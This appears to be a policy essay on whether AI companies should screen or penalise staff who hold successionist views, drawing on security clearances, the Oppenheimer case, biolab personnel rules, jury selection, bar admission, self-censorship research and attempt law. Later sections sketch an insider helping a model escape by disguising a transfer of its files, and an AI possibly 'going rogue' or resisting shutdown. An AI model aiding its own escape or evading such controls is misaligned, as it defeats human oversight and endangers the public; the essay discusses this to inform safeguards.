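Applicants denied a security clearance can see the reasons, reply to them and appeal to a panel within the government. Judges rarely review whether a denial was correct because of *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan lost his job at a submarine base after the Navy denied him a clearance over his criminal convictions and past drinking. The Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could check whether the Navy had followed its procedures, but not whether it was right to deny the clearance. The majority thought predicting who might betray secrets was a job for the executive branch.

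That same year, in *Webster v. Doe*, the Court ruled that a man could pursue constitutional claims against the CIA, which had dismissed him after he disclosed that he was gay. Someone refused a clearance might therefore get a hearing if he first found evidence that the government had refused it to punish an opinion.

### J. Robert Oppenheimer and the hydrogen bomb

The most famous clearance case shows how an official can use a security review to win a policy argument. J. Robert Oppenheimer had led the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb. In 1949 he chaired a committee of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of nuclear weapons. That October, the committee recommended against a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb. Three months later, President Truman ordered the work to go ahead.

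In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission suspended J. Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance and sent him a list of charges. Most concerned his Communist friends and relatives in the 1930s and 1940s, which the government had known about for years. The last charge was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb, even after President Truman decided to develop it, and had discouraged other scientists from working on it.

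A three-man board heard Oppenheimer's case in the spring of 1954. The physicist Edward Teller, who had championed the hydrogen bomb, testified that he thought Oppenheimer was loyal but wanted the country's vital interests "in hands which I understand better, and therefore trust more". The board agreed that Oppenheimer was loyal, but two of its members recommended against restoring his clearance, partly because his attitude toward the hydrogen bomb made them doubt whether he should take part in future defense work.

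That is a version of the fitness argument, and it is weaker than it sounds. Oppenheimer's job was to give his honest opinion when the government asked for advice, and the board then treated that opinion as evidence that he was unfit to advise. An AI company would make the same mistake if it asked a researcher whether a model might have feelings, disliked her answer and concluded that she was on the machines' side.

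In June 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission voted 4–1 against restoring J. Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance, the day before his consulting contract expired. It based the decision on his associations and on what it called "fundamental defects" in his character. The best evidence of such defects was that he had lied to security officers in 1943 about a friend's approach to him on behalf of the Soviet Union. The majority insisted that he had been entitled to his opinion on the hydrogen bomb and that it had not counted against him.

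Later officials did not believe this. The Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Oppenheimer's security clearance* lists his opposition to the hydrogen bomb among the supposed character flaws behind the ruling. In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision. She did so because the process had been flawed and had violated the commission's own regulations, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022). Her order also said that the commission's political leaders had wanted to discredit him in public debates over nuclear weapons, as the Washington Examiner's *Oppenheimer wrongly stripped of security clearance, US says* reports.

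Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman, had opposed Oppenheimer over the hydrogen bomb. He received FBI reports of conversations between Oppenheimer and his lawyers, then voted on the case. The commission's written rules prevented none of this. At an AI company, an executive who wants to release a model early should have no part in deciding whether a researcher who objects is reliable. The same applies to a safety team that wants to get rid of a colleague who thinks its fears are exaggerated.

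### Dangerous pathogens

Biologists who work with anthrax or Ebola could kill many people, and at least one seems to have tried. In 2008 the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist, had sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. He kept working with anthrax for years after the attacks, and killed himself before prosecutors could charge him.

The government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity whether everyone with access to such germs should go through something like the nuclear program. The board's minutes (NSABB 2009) use the term "insider threat" much as critics of successionists do. Researchers already had to pass an FBI check against criminal and other records. A microbiologist with a clean record would pass that check even if she thought the planet would be better off without people.

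In *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009), NSABB advised against a new national personnel reliability program. It found too little evidence that such programs identify dangerous insiders to justify the burden on laboratories. In slides from that April, the board warned that an overly burdensome program could drive away responsible scientists, whose vaccines and diagnostic tests are the best defense against an outbreak. The board preferred attentive managers and a culture in which colleagues report worrying behavior.

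The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) adds a reason not to rely on screening. The people accused or convicted in several major American terrorism and espionage cases had already passed it. A person may also form bad intentions years after passing, so staff also need to be monitored once the work starts.

The US government did not fully accept the board's advice. Rules introduced in 2012 require laboratories holding the most dangerous agents to assess whether staff are suitable and to keep monitoring them, but largely leave the details to each laboratory.

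AI companies resemble biology laboratories more than missile silos. They compete for scarce experts, who can leave, and the people who could do the most damage are often the ones best able to prevent it. But AI companies can more easily enforce a rule that two people must act together. NSABB's *Public Consultation on Personnel Reliability* records little support for such a rule among the scientists consulted. A thief in a laboratory needs only a speck of bacteria, which he can grow elsewhere, and a colleague across the room may not notice him taking it. The files of a large AI model are enormous, and a computer can block anyone from copying them until a second person approves.

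### Jurors who oppose the death penalty

Jury selection is the only one of these systems where courts have spent decades working out when an opinion makes someone unable to do a job. In *Witherspoon v. Illinois* (1968), a prosecutor had removed 47 potential jurors, nearly half of those available, because they had scruples about the death penalty. The Supreme Court overturned the death sentence, holding that a state could exclude jurors who made it unmistakably clear that they would automatically vote against the death penalty, but not those who merely opposed it.

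The U.S. Supreme Court relaxed this rule by seven votes to two in *Wainwright v. Witt* (1985). A judge now asks whether a juror's views would "prevent or substantially impair the performance of his duties" under the instructions and the oath. The juror in *Witt* had said she was afraid her beliefs would interfere with judging the defendant's guilt. Judges no longer have to be certain what a juror would do, which broadened the range of people courts could exclude (Capital Punishment in Context, *Death Qualification*). *Standard for Juror Exclusion in a Capital Case* (Hays, 1986) called the new test poorly reasoned.

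Even the looser test has safeguards that the nuclear program lacks. It protects a juror who hates the death penalty but would follow the law. Lawyers for both sides can question her in front of a judge who has no stake in the result. Since *Morgan v. Illinois* (1992), defendants have also been able to exclude jurors who would automatically vote for death. In a 1987 case from Mississippi, the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed that wrongly excluding even one eligible juror over their views on the death penalty invalidates a death sentence.

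A judge can reasonably exclude a juror on thin evidence because the juror loses little and may serve on another jury next month. A company that excludes an AI researcher from her specialty does her much more harm, so it should have better evidence.

The test may also affect verdicts on guilt. People who oppose the death penalty tend to differ from other jurors in more than this view, and some studies found that juries without them were more likely to convict. In *Lockhart v. McCree* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court majority assumed for the sake of argument that this was true, but still allowed states to remove such jurors before the jury considered guilt. An AI company that removed everyone with successionist sympathies from its release team would probably also lose most of the members who worry about whether its models can suffer, which would unintentionally change the team's decisions on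 that question.

### Admission to the bar

Clients and courts depend on lawyers' honesty, so every state examines bar applicants' character. Sara Baird passed Arizona's written bar exam, but the state refused to process her application because she wouldn't say whether she had ever belonged to the Communist Party or any organization that advocated overthrowing the government by force. In *Baird v. State Bar of Arizona* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled for her, 5–4. Justice Hugo Black wrote for four justices that "views and beliefs are immune from bar association inquisitions".

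Justice Potter Stewart cast the fifth vote, objecting more narrowly that the question covered people who had joined an organization without knowing its aims. On the same day, he voted with the dissenters from the first case in *Law Students Civil Rights Research Council v. Wadmond*, which let New York ask applicants whether they had knowingly joined such a group and, if so, whether they intended to further its aims. An examiner may therefore ask about some beliefs, as long as the examiner also asks what the applicant intends to do.

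Illinois has refused to admit two men to the bar for reasons connected with their convictions. One was George Anastaplo, a veteran of the Second World War, who told a bar committee in 1950 that people have a right to overthrow an oppressive government, a view he took from the Declaration of Independence. When the committee then asked whether he was a Communist, he refused on principle to answer. The Supreme Court upheld his exclusion in 1961 by five votes to four. Nobody ever produced evidence that he was a Communist. He spent his career teaching, much of it at a law school, and never practiced law.

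Matthew Hale led the World Church of the Creator, the white supremacist group that Christopher Peterson, the demoted Wisconsin supervisor, belonged to. Hale passed the Illinois bar exam in 1998 and said he would obey the rules for lawyers. A character committee rejected him in 1999, finding his mission of spreading racial hatred incompatible with a lawyer's responsibility to uphold the law for everyone. Two days later Benjamin Smith, a follower who had testified for him, began a series of shootings that killed two people and wounded nine. The Illinois Supreme Court declined to hear Hale's appeal. Justice James Heiple dissented, saying the court should decide whether a state may refuse someone a license over statements for which it might not be able to disbar a lawyer.

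In 2004 a jury convicted Hale of soliciting the murder of a federal judge, and he received a 40-year sentence. The committee was probably right that he would make a bad lawyer, but refusing him a license didn't prevent the crime, which he didn't need a license to commit. People also remember his case because of how it ended. Excluding Anastaplo did nothing for public safety. A committee could not have reliably told which man was dangerous from their opinions about law and government alone, and Hale's record of organizing and recruiting was much better evidence.

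### Duties, authority and people at the top

The nuclear and jury systems can test people against their duties because those duties are written down. A missile officer must launch on a valid order and never without one. A juror must follow the judge's instructions. Most jobs at AI companies don't have such definite duties. A manager may expect the same engineer to be cautious and to beat a competitor to market, and then no one can say whether her philosophy would impair her work. A company could define duties more clearly for a few roles. For example, it could require the person on duty to shut down a model when certain alarms go off, whatever he thinks of the model's inner life, and an examiner could then ask him whether he would do it.

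Public authority is harder for an AI company to supply. Legislatures decide which crimes carry the death penalty, and elected presidents set nuclear policy, so a juror or missile officer who won't do the job is refusing something that the public has chosen, however indirectly. An AI company that rejects an engineer because she won't serve its mission is enforcing a mission that its founders chose and can change. The company could gain some credibility by letting an outsider hear appeals, but it would still lack public authority. The government had that authority in its case against Eugene Robel and could claim to be protecting the whole country, but it still lost.

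The other jobs open to an excluded person matter too. VanderMolen could have gone back to intelligence work, as his examiners had recommended, and the Air Force had many such posts. A small AI company, by contrast, may have no harmless job that suits a specialist in training frontier models.

All these systems examine people in the lower and middle ranks far more closely than those at the top. The Personnel Reliability Program covers the officer who turns the key but not the president who gives the order. The clearance guidelines also exempt the president, the vice president, members of Congress, Supreme Court justices and federal judges. The usual defense is that voters choose presidents and legislators, and that senators question judges before confirming them. Nobody outside an AI company elects or confirms its chief executive, so a company that examined its engineers' views on human extinction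 could not use this defense to exempt the chief executive.

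## What happens to open inquiry when the view is punished?

Anyone who judges people's convictions has to rely on what those people will admit, and they admit less after seeing someone else suffer for it. The Air Force discharged Captain Larry Tilley after he reported his doubts about nuclear weapons, which presumably made other missile officers less willing to report their own. People under threat hide their views long before they change them, so everyone else knows less about who believes what.

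An invented example shows how punishing a view can make denials of it less informative. Suppose 100 of an AI company's 1,000 researchers are successionists, and a manager who knows the total but not the names asks each researcher in turn. If there is no penalty for saying yes, perhaps 80 of the 100 admit it. The manager then has 920 denials, of which 20, about 2%, are false. If the company fires anyone who says yes, perhaps only 10 admit it, and 90 of the 990 denials, about 9%, are false. She knew before asking that any given researcher had a 10% chance of being a successionist, so she learns almost nothing from a denial. This also hurts the 900 researchers who reject successionism, because saying so does little to convince her.

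Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had a similar problem in November 2026, although nobody threatened his job. Williams describes handover as extremely unpopular with the public, so Amodei had a reason to deny supporting it whatever he believed. Mowshowitz accepts that the denial fits Amodei's record, but he thinks most AI leaders know that people don't want a handover, have no better plan, and are "mumbling applause light terms", meaning phrases that please an audience and commit the speaker to very little.

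The economist Timur Kuran calls this kind of concealment "preference falsification" in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). He used it to explain why the fall of Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989 surprised nearly everyone, including dissidents. Millions of people had hidden their opposition, so nobody knew how many others shared it. A government that relied on AI researchers' public statements could be equally surprised by what they wanted. It might overlook successionists who hid their views, or imagine far more of them than there are.

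### The guests on the hotel balcony

In September 2025 the journalist Sigal Samuel attended an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences about building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace humanity. She described it the following May in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). The guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that help shape US policy on AI. The organizers let her in on the condition that she name only the keynote speakers. She says they set this condition because the guests know their view is taboo.

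Over drinks, a researcher from one of the major AI companies told Samuel that it would be okay if humans didn't survive, because AIs have learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them. Her readers don't know who he is, or whether he decides when models are safe to release or works on something harmless, and his managers may not know what he thinks. If he had published the argument under his own name, a colleague could have replied that a library also preserves the human spirit in this sense, and that few people would die to save a library.

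Without the promise of anonymity, he might have kept quiet, and the public would have learned even less. Private events often have anonymity rules for ordinary reasons, so fear of punishment may explain only part of why this event had one.

The organizer, Daniel Faggella, says the same things in public. Before an earlier symposium, he told a reporter that the event was about "posthuman transition", according to an extract republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. He runs his own business, so he has no employer who could fire him. Other well-known successionists also have secure positions. Richard Sutton is a professor with a Turing Award, and Larry Page co-founded Google. Guillaume Verdon wrote under the pseudonym Beff Jezos until Forbes identified him in 2023. So the public hears mostly from secure and unusually committed people, and has to guess what ordinary engineers who depend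 on their salaries think.

A view is harder to answer when people discuss it mainly in private. One opponent, the former congressman Brad Carson, spoke at the New York event and said he wanted AI to remain a tool. Faggella called him brave and told him the room was probably the only one in the country where most people disagreed with him. Some of the guests also disagreed with replacing humans and hoped to merge them with machines instead. If employers had penalized people for attending, Carson's side would have had fewer chances to persuade anyone, and guests with milder views would probably have been the first to stay away.

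Dan Hendrycks suggested in AI Frontiers that accelerationists keep quiet "certainly in public and possibly also in their work". That silence might still protect the public, because someone who can't tell a meeting that human extinction would be acceptable has to find another reason for taking a risk, and he might fail. But he may easily find one. He could say that a competitor is about to release a similar model, and his colleagues would then argue about the competitor without discussing his real reason.

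### Evidence from frightened professors

No survey appears to have asked AI researchers whether they hide successionist opinions. The best evidence on fear of this kind comes from universities.

*The Academic Mind* (1958), by Paul Lazarsfeld and Wagner Thielens, reports face-to-face interviews with 2,451 social scientists at 165 American colleges in the spring of 1955, soon after Senator Joseph McCarthy's campaign against Communists had peaked. About 40% sometimes worried that a student would pass on a distorted version of something they had said and give people a false idea of their politics. Only 9% said they had toned down something they had written to avoid controversy. The historian Ellen Schrecker later estimated that colleges dismissed about a hundred academics for political reasons in those years, so far more academics worried than were dismissed. Professors who were really frightened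 might not have trusted the interviewer enough to say so.

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, repeated the question about toning down in *Silence in the Classroom* (2024), a survey of 6,269 faculty members at 55 colleges and universities, and 35% said they had done it. The comparison is rough because the new survey took place online and covered every subject, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. The results therefore don't show that American academics are four times as frightened as they were under McCarthy.

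For *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* (2024), Clark and colleagues interviewed 41 professors to find out which conclusions psychologists treated as taboo, then surveyed 470 professors about ten of those conclusions. One of the ten was that bias against women is not the main reason for their scarcity in some sciences. Professors who were more confident that a taboo conclusion was true censored themselves more. Anyone judging the field by what its members said aloud would therefore have underestimated support for these conclusions.

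Tenured psychology professors, who are very hard to fire, reported as much self-censorship as untenured ones. If AI researchers are similar, a company could promise never to fire anyone for an opinion and its employees could still keep quiet, because people also fear their colleagues' contempt. But these are self-reports from psychologists, and successionism may work differently. Psychologists who keep quiet about sex differences usually think they have evidence that others are ignoring, while successionists may keep quiet because they half suspect that their opinion is monstrous.

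People become more cautious when they don't know what got someone else into trouble. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. In a letter, they said they feared that how colleagues heard about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

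The dispute had nothing to do with successionism. But a colleague who can't tell which account is right has to guess which conduct is risky, and playing it safe means avoiding a lot of conduct that OpenAI says it allows. An engineer at xAI who read Michael Druggan's post about losing his job over "AI philosophy" would have had a similar problem, since the phrase could cover almost anything Druggan had written about AI.

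### Peter Singer in Germany

The Australian utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer faced people who tried to stop his moral argument instead of answering it. He had argued in *Practical Ethics* that parents and doctors should sometimes be able to end the life of a severely disabled newborn. In June 1989 he was due to speak at a symposium on bioengineering, ethics and mental disability in Marburg, West Germany. One of the organizers was Lebenshilfe, an association for people with intellectual disabilities and their parents.

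Disabled people's groups and others protested. The Nazis had murdered disabled people on an enormous scale and called it euthanasia, and many protesters thought that merely debating whether some disabled babies should live would insult and endanger living disabled people. Lebenshilfe withdrew the invitation, and the organizers then cancelled the whole symposium. The University of Dortmund also cancelled a lecture by Singer.

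Singer did get to speak in Saarbrücken. In *On Being Silenced in Germany* (1991), he recounts that part of the audience whistled and shouted until the chairman invited the protesters to explain their objections. Some thought he belonged to the far right. One suggested that he had no experience of Nazism, and was surprised to hear that his parents were Jewish refugees from Austria and that three of his grandparents had died in the camps. The exchange didn't strengthen his argument about babies, but it corrected a mistake that would have persisted if the talk had been cancelled.

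The protests soon affected people other than Singer. Hartmut Kliemt, a philosopher at the University of Duisburg, had to abandon a course that used *Practical Ethics* as its main text after protesters repeatedly disrupted it. In 1991, organizers cancelled an international conference on applied ethics in Kirchberg, Austria, because of opposition to Singer and some of the other speakers. That May, when Singer came to the University of Zurich to talk about animals, protesters chanted for him to get out, and one of them tore off his glasses and broke them.

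The campaign failed to suppress the argument. Singer reports that the German edition of his book sold more copies in the year after June 1989 than in the previous five years combined. The campaign did more harm to people who taught and studied ethics in German, including those who wanted to show that Singer was wrong.

The protesters still had a point that applies to successionism. Singer expected them to treat whether people like them should have lived as an interesting question. Successionists expect everyone to treat whether AI should replace humanity the same way. It is reasonable to find that offensive, and nobody owes Faggella a polite hearing. But the protesters in Saarbrücken stated their case forcefully without preventing the lecture, and they learned something new about their opponent.

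### From successionists to their neighbors

In the autumn of 2026, criticism of people who would accept human extinction spread within about three months to people who worry about chatbots' feelings.

Hendrycks took an early step on 9 September, when he shifted the main charge from accelerationists to utilitarians. Sixteen days later, Sibarium (2026) borrowed Hendrycks's phrase in *‘Suicidal Compassion’*, a Washington Free Beacon article about people at Anthropic. Its main subject was Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on Claude's constitution, the document Anthropic uses to train the model's values. Carlsmith had written in a blog post that AIs might soon be conscious, and that treating them purely as property could be a moral catastrophe comparable to slavery, though he added that he was not saying AI is slavery. The headline described Anthropic officials as thinking AI "Might Be Justified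 in Going Rogue".

On 6 October, Torres argued that the word "successionism" was too narrow because a pro-extinction outlook runs through what Torres calls the dominant worldview of Silicon Valley. In November, Williams accused the whole effective altruism movement of being "too open to handing the future to AI" (*Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, 2026). In early December, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, called efforts to protect the welfare of AI models "very dangerous" (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake*, 2026).

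These critics don't form a single campaign, and some of their arguments have nothing to do with successionism. Suleyman, for example, thinks that telling models during training that their welfare matters will make them very hard to control, a prediction researchers could test. None of this criticism prevents anyone from doing research.

The trouble would start if penalties followed the same route. These positions are easy to confuse because they share premises. Someone might think that:

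1. AIs may be able to feel.
2. If they can, their suffering matters.
3. It matters as much as equal suffering in humans.
4. So humans should give way if AIs would have better lives.

Many people who accept the first two statements reject the fourth. Someone who wants to keep successionists out of AI may still treat belief in the first as a warning sign, because nearly everyone who reaches the fourth through concern for wellbeing accepted the first along the way. A researcher studying whether models have feelings would then have reason to choose another subject.

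If punishing the view made researchers afraid to study whether AIs have feelings, that would be bad for people who want humanity to survive. The utilitarian argument for replacement fails if AIs feel nothing, but researchers can't establish this without studying the question. If AIs do have feelings, humans will need to know it to work out how to live with them without being replaced. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit, who opposes successionism, says he thinks flat denials that AIs could matter morally are unsound, and he expects AIs to undermine them by arguing on their own behalf.

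The categories also widen because critics disagree about how common successionism is. The essay *why i am not a successionist* expresses concern that a large fraction of the AI safety community would welcome humanity's replacement by a sufficiently good AI, but Scott Alexander thinks almost everyone there opposes successionism. If a company tried to exclude successionists while its managers disagreed this much about who counts as one, it might exclude a handful of people or half its safety team.

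### The case for stigma

If someone said it would be fine to replace the entire population of Portugal with robots, his colleagues would soon avoid him. They wouldn't need to show that he was likely to do it, and few people would accuse them of intolerance. A successionist says the same about every country, so it would be strange if decent people had to be more polite about that view.

Kulveit, who considers successionist ideas "false and dangerous", gives a reason to think that polite argument won't be enough. He thinks these ideas relieve the pain of thinking about AI risk, and that this pain is worst for the people closest to building AI. If a belief makes someone feel like a hero for doing what he was going to do anyway, he has little reason to look hard for its flaws, though his friends' disapproval might give him one.

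Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, wants disapproval on a much larger scale. In *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI development* (2023), he argued that if the public came to see developing human-level AI as immoral, the industry would lose recruits, investors and allies. Stigma can act faster than legislation, and it can cross borders. Because Miller's proposal targets the whole industry, it would cover both successionists and cautious engineers who love humanity. Miller also co-authored Clark's survey of self-censoring psychologists, so he knows better than most how well social pressure works on academics. He can still consistently condemn people for building something dangerous and defend their right to publish unpopular findings.

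Critics of successionism are also exercising freedom of speech. If every harsh word counted as an attack on open inquiry, successionists could say that humanity should end and nobody could call that appalling. John Stuart Mill worried about social pressure, but he still thought people were free to avoid someone whose opinions they disliked and to warn others about him. To fire someone for a belief, a manager has to define the forbidden belief and decide who holds it, whereas each critic can make up his own mind and change it later.

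People who are stigmatized unfairly have no formal way to appeal, and crowds are bad at telling similar views apart. One commenter on Kulveit's essay objected to explaining an opponent's psychology before answering his arguments, and pointed out that someone could write much the same essay about people who fear AI. Kulveit replied that explaining why an ideology spreads tends to weaken it, almost regardless of which ideology it is. That is a good reason for caution, because the technique would also weaken true ideologies. It is fairer to use it after showing that the view is false. Kulveit does give some arguments against the view in an appendix, such as that most humans want their children to inherit the future and that a wiser humanity could always decide on a handover later.

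The essay *why i am not a successionist* also argues its case, by comparing the evolution of chimps into humans with a story about chimps who raise llamas for meat. The llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilize the chimps and take over. Many people who are comfortable with the first change will dislike the second, even though the llamas are kind. A successionist can reply that chimps might have been wrong to object, but the story gives him an argument to answer, which shunning him would not.

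Stigma from outside the industry also might not discourage this view within it. The writer Jasmine Sun, in an interview summarized by Qureshi, says that "doomer" has become Silicon Valley's lowest-status label, while companies gain status by announcing that they will replace all human labor. Cautious people there may therefore be more afraid to speak than reckless ones. Faggella advertises his questions as "unpolite" and "uncouth", and he would probably lose some of his audience if they became respectable. Condemnation might shame a hesitant engineer into reconsidering, but it might also make the next symposium more appealing to people who enjoy shocking others.

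### When the philosopher works at an AI company

One way to protect inquiry would be to leave philosophers alone and be stricter with people who operate AI systems. A philosopher's job includes following arguments to unpleasant conclusions, and publishing a paper doesn't release a model. Sun gives a reason to pay more attention to the people who build AI. So few of them have the skill to work on the most advanced systems that their personal beliefs can affect decisions for a whole civilization.

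This works well for someone like Singer, who has no access to any model's training, but less well for philosophers employed by AI companies, several of whom have influential jobs. Carlsmith is one, and another, Amanda Askell, heads the Anthropic team that works on Claude's personality. Their ideas about what AIs deserve could plausibly affect what Claude tells millions of users and how it responds when someone wants to shut it down.

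Carlsmith published his post in May 2025, months before he joined Anthropic. If critics can use such writing to argue that he shouldn't have his job, then the exemption for philosophers protects only those who will never want to work in the industry. A graduate student with an idea about AI rights would have to consider how it might look to an employer in ten years. Many would write about something else, and AI companies would be left to choose among philosophers who had either never thought seriously about the question or hidden their conclusions.

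The public has some right to examine what a person in Carlsmith's position does. Claude's constitution is public, so critics can check whether it tells the model to accept human oversight, and object to particular sentences if it doesn't. The company can ask someone who disagrees with Carlsmith to review his drafts, and can leave the rules about shutting models down to a group whose members hold different views. These checks would also catch a bad idea from an author who had never published any philosophy.

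They wouldn't remove his influence completely. A person who drafts a long document makes many small choices of wording that no reviewer will question, and his sympathies may affect them. But his critics know which sympathies to look for, because he has explained them at length under his own name. Anthropic knows far more about Carlsmith's views than any company is likely to know about those of the cheerful researcher on the hotel balcony.

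## Where does holding the view end and acting on it begin?

Publishing a philosophy essay is plainly different from disabling a model's safeguards, but a lot of conduct falls between the two. Suppose a researcher at an AI company believes that AI should replace humanity. She could:

1. keep the belief to herself
2. argue for it in a seminar or a paper
3. campaign for it in public
4. campaign for it in her employer's name
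5. refuse to promise that she will perform a particular duty, such as shutting down a model when an alarm goes off
6. announce that she will not perform it
7. make lawful choices, within her own discretion, that favor humanity's replacement
8. secretly depart from her instructions
9. sabotage a safeguard

The list runs roughly from thought to action, but later items aren't always more harmful. A hundred slightly lenient decisions about safety tests might do more damage than an open refusal to shut a model down, because an employer who hears the refusal can give the job to someone else.

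### What has happened to people so far

People who keep the belief private mostly escape penalties because nobody can identify them. Teslo did not name the man who expected an AI to rule humanity, and Sigal Samuel did not name the guest who thought it would be okay if humans didn't survive. Such a person's employer can learn of the belief only if he admits it or a friend repeats what he said.

It is easy to prove that someone wrote a paper or gave a talk, but hard to tell whether they believe its conclusion. A philosopher may defend a conclusion in a seminar to find out what is wrong with it. Peter Singer lost speaking invitations over arguments he did accept. Joe Carlsmith's essay on AI rights brought him hostile press, but Anthropic hired him after he published it.

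Michael Druggan says he lost his job over his public advocacy, while Richard Sutton has faced no obvious penalty for his. Anyone can read what they said, but outsiders can't easily find out why an employer reacted to it. Benjamin De Kraker, another xAI engineer, posted his personal ranking of AI models in February 2025 and included the entry "Grok 3 (TBD)". By his account, quoted in Windows Central, xAI told him to delete the post or lose his job because he had acknowledged Grok 3's existence, which the company had already done itself. He refused and left. If he is right, xAI treated a harmless opinion as a leak. An employer who disliked a successionist's essay could also treat it as a leak if it mentioned a product.

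No AI company appears to have penalized anyone for advocating succession in its name. Whether someone was speaking for a company is fairly easy to prove, because it usually depends on visible things such as the account and the job title. OpenAI avoided similar confusion about who was speaking when it published Dean Ball's lecture with a note that the views were his own.

The best-documented refusals to commit to a duty come from the military. The Air Force took Captain Larry Tilley off missile duty after he voiced doubts about launching, and a court let that decision stand but ruled his discharge unlawful. An employer who hears such doubts doesn't have to guess how a philosophy might affect someone's work, because the person has said that it might.

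Even an announced intention to depart from a duty can be a complicated case, as the suspension of an American prosecutor shows. In August 2022 Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, suspended Andrew Warren, the elected chief prosecutor for the Tampa area. *Opening the Door* recounts that DeSantis accused him of neglect of duty, partly because Warren had signed statements pledging not to prosecute people over abortions or gender-affirming treatment. Warren sued. In January 2024 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protected his support for the abortion statement, but not his policies on low-level offenses and bicycle stops or his performance in the job, according to Talking Points Memo's *Appellate Court Keeps Alive Case Of 'Reform' Prosecutor Suspended By DeSantis*. The trial court had to decide whether DeSantis would have suspended him on the unprotected grounds alone. The judges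 later withdrew this opinion and substituted another, *Andrew H. Warren v. Ron DeSantis*, so the first is more useful as an illustration than as a precedent.

The judges separated what Warren had said he would do from what he had done. That distinction makes sense for an elected official with wide discretion over whom to charge. Courthouse News quotes Judge Jill Pryor as saying, "Voters elected Warren; DeSantis did not appoint him." A safety researcher is not elected, and if she told her manager that she would ignore a shutdown alarm, the manager would be foolish to wait for one before acting.

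The closest public case of someone departing from instructions also comes from xAI. In February 2025, users found instructions telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI's chief engineer blamed a former OpenAI employee. The altered text was proof of the change, and a good log would show who made it, but neither would establish that person's motive. Nothing suggests that the employee wanted AI to replace people.

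Nobody appears to have sabotaged an AI company's safeguards on successionist grounds.

### What criminal law waits for

Criminal law mostly punishes people only for what they do. Gilberto Valle, a New York police officer with no criminal record, wrote to strangers online about kidnapping, killing and eating women he knew, including his wife. A jury convicted him of conspiracy to kidnap, but the trial judge overturned the verdict. Judge Parker (2015), in *United States v. Valle*, explains why a federal appeals court upheld that decision. Investigators had classed Valle's conversations with 21 people as fantasy and those with three others as real plans, but both groups contained the same kinds of dates, prices and claims of surveillance. In the supposedly real conversations, he agreed to kidnap three women on the same day, thousands of miles apart. He never learned who his correspondents were,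 and he owned none of the elaborate equipment he described.

If an engineer wrote stories with strangers about helping an AI escape, prosecutors would need evidence that she and somebody else had really agreed to help one escape before they could convict her of conspiracy.

The trial judge also worried that jurors may have held Valle to a higher standard because prosecutors kept reminding them that he was a police officer. That is a fair complaint about a criminal trial, but a police chief deciding whether to give Valle a gun could reasonably apply a higher standard, and so could a company deciding who controls a dangerous model.

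Valle did use a restricted police database to look up a woman he knew, though department rules allowed only official use. The jury convicted him of a federal computer crime for this, and the appeals court reversed that conviction too. The statute punishes people who exceed their authorized access, and the judges found it unclear whether that covered someone who used permitted access for a forbidden purpose. Courts read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favor. EFF, a digital rights group, welcomed the ruling because employers could otherwise have made it a crime to check a baseball score at work. The Supreme Court adopted the same reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021).

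So a researcher who is allowed to open a model's files does not commit this crime by opening them to plan a theft. She may have broken her employer's rules, and taking the files could violate other laws, such as those on trade secrets.

Attempting a crime is itself illegal, so prosecutors don't have to wait until the crime is complete. Older tests for attempt mostly measured how close the person had come to finishing. The Model Penal Code, a model statute that many American states have drawn on, focuses on what the person has already done. Section 5.01 requires a "substantial step" in a course of conduct planned to end in the crime, and its drafters meant this to catch more people, according to *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code*, part of a legal treatise. The step must also strongly corroborate the person's criminal purpose. LexPlug's *State v. Latraverse* describes a man who drove to his intended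 victim's home late at night with incendiary materials and a threatening note. The court upheld his conviction for attempt, although he had not started a fire.

Suppose an engineer publishes an essay in March arguing that AIs deserve to be free. In April she tells a friend that she would help one escape if it asked. In May she looks up who approves transfers of model files, and in June she writes a program to disguise such a transfer. The essay and the remark aren't substantial steps. Looking up the approvers might be part of her job. Writing the program probably is a substantial step, if prosecutors can show why she wrote it, but she might run it the same afternoon, leaving little time to stop her.

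The arsonist had to gather his materials and drive to a house, which gave someone a chance to notice him. An insider has done much of her preparation by getting the job. Once a model's files have left the company, nobody can be sure of recovering every copy, and if a model escaped and did enough harm, there might be no courts left to try her. The law of attempt therefore leaves little time to prevent the worst cases, and the threat of prison may not deter someone who expects such an outcome. Agreeing to commit a crime, or asking someone else to commit one, can itself be a crime, so prosecutors can step in earlier when two people are involved, but not when someone acts alone.

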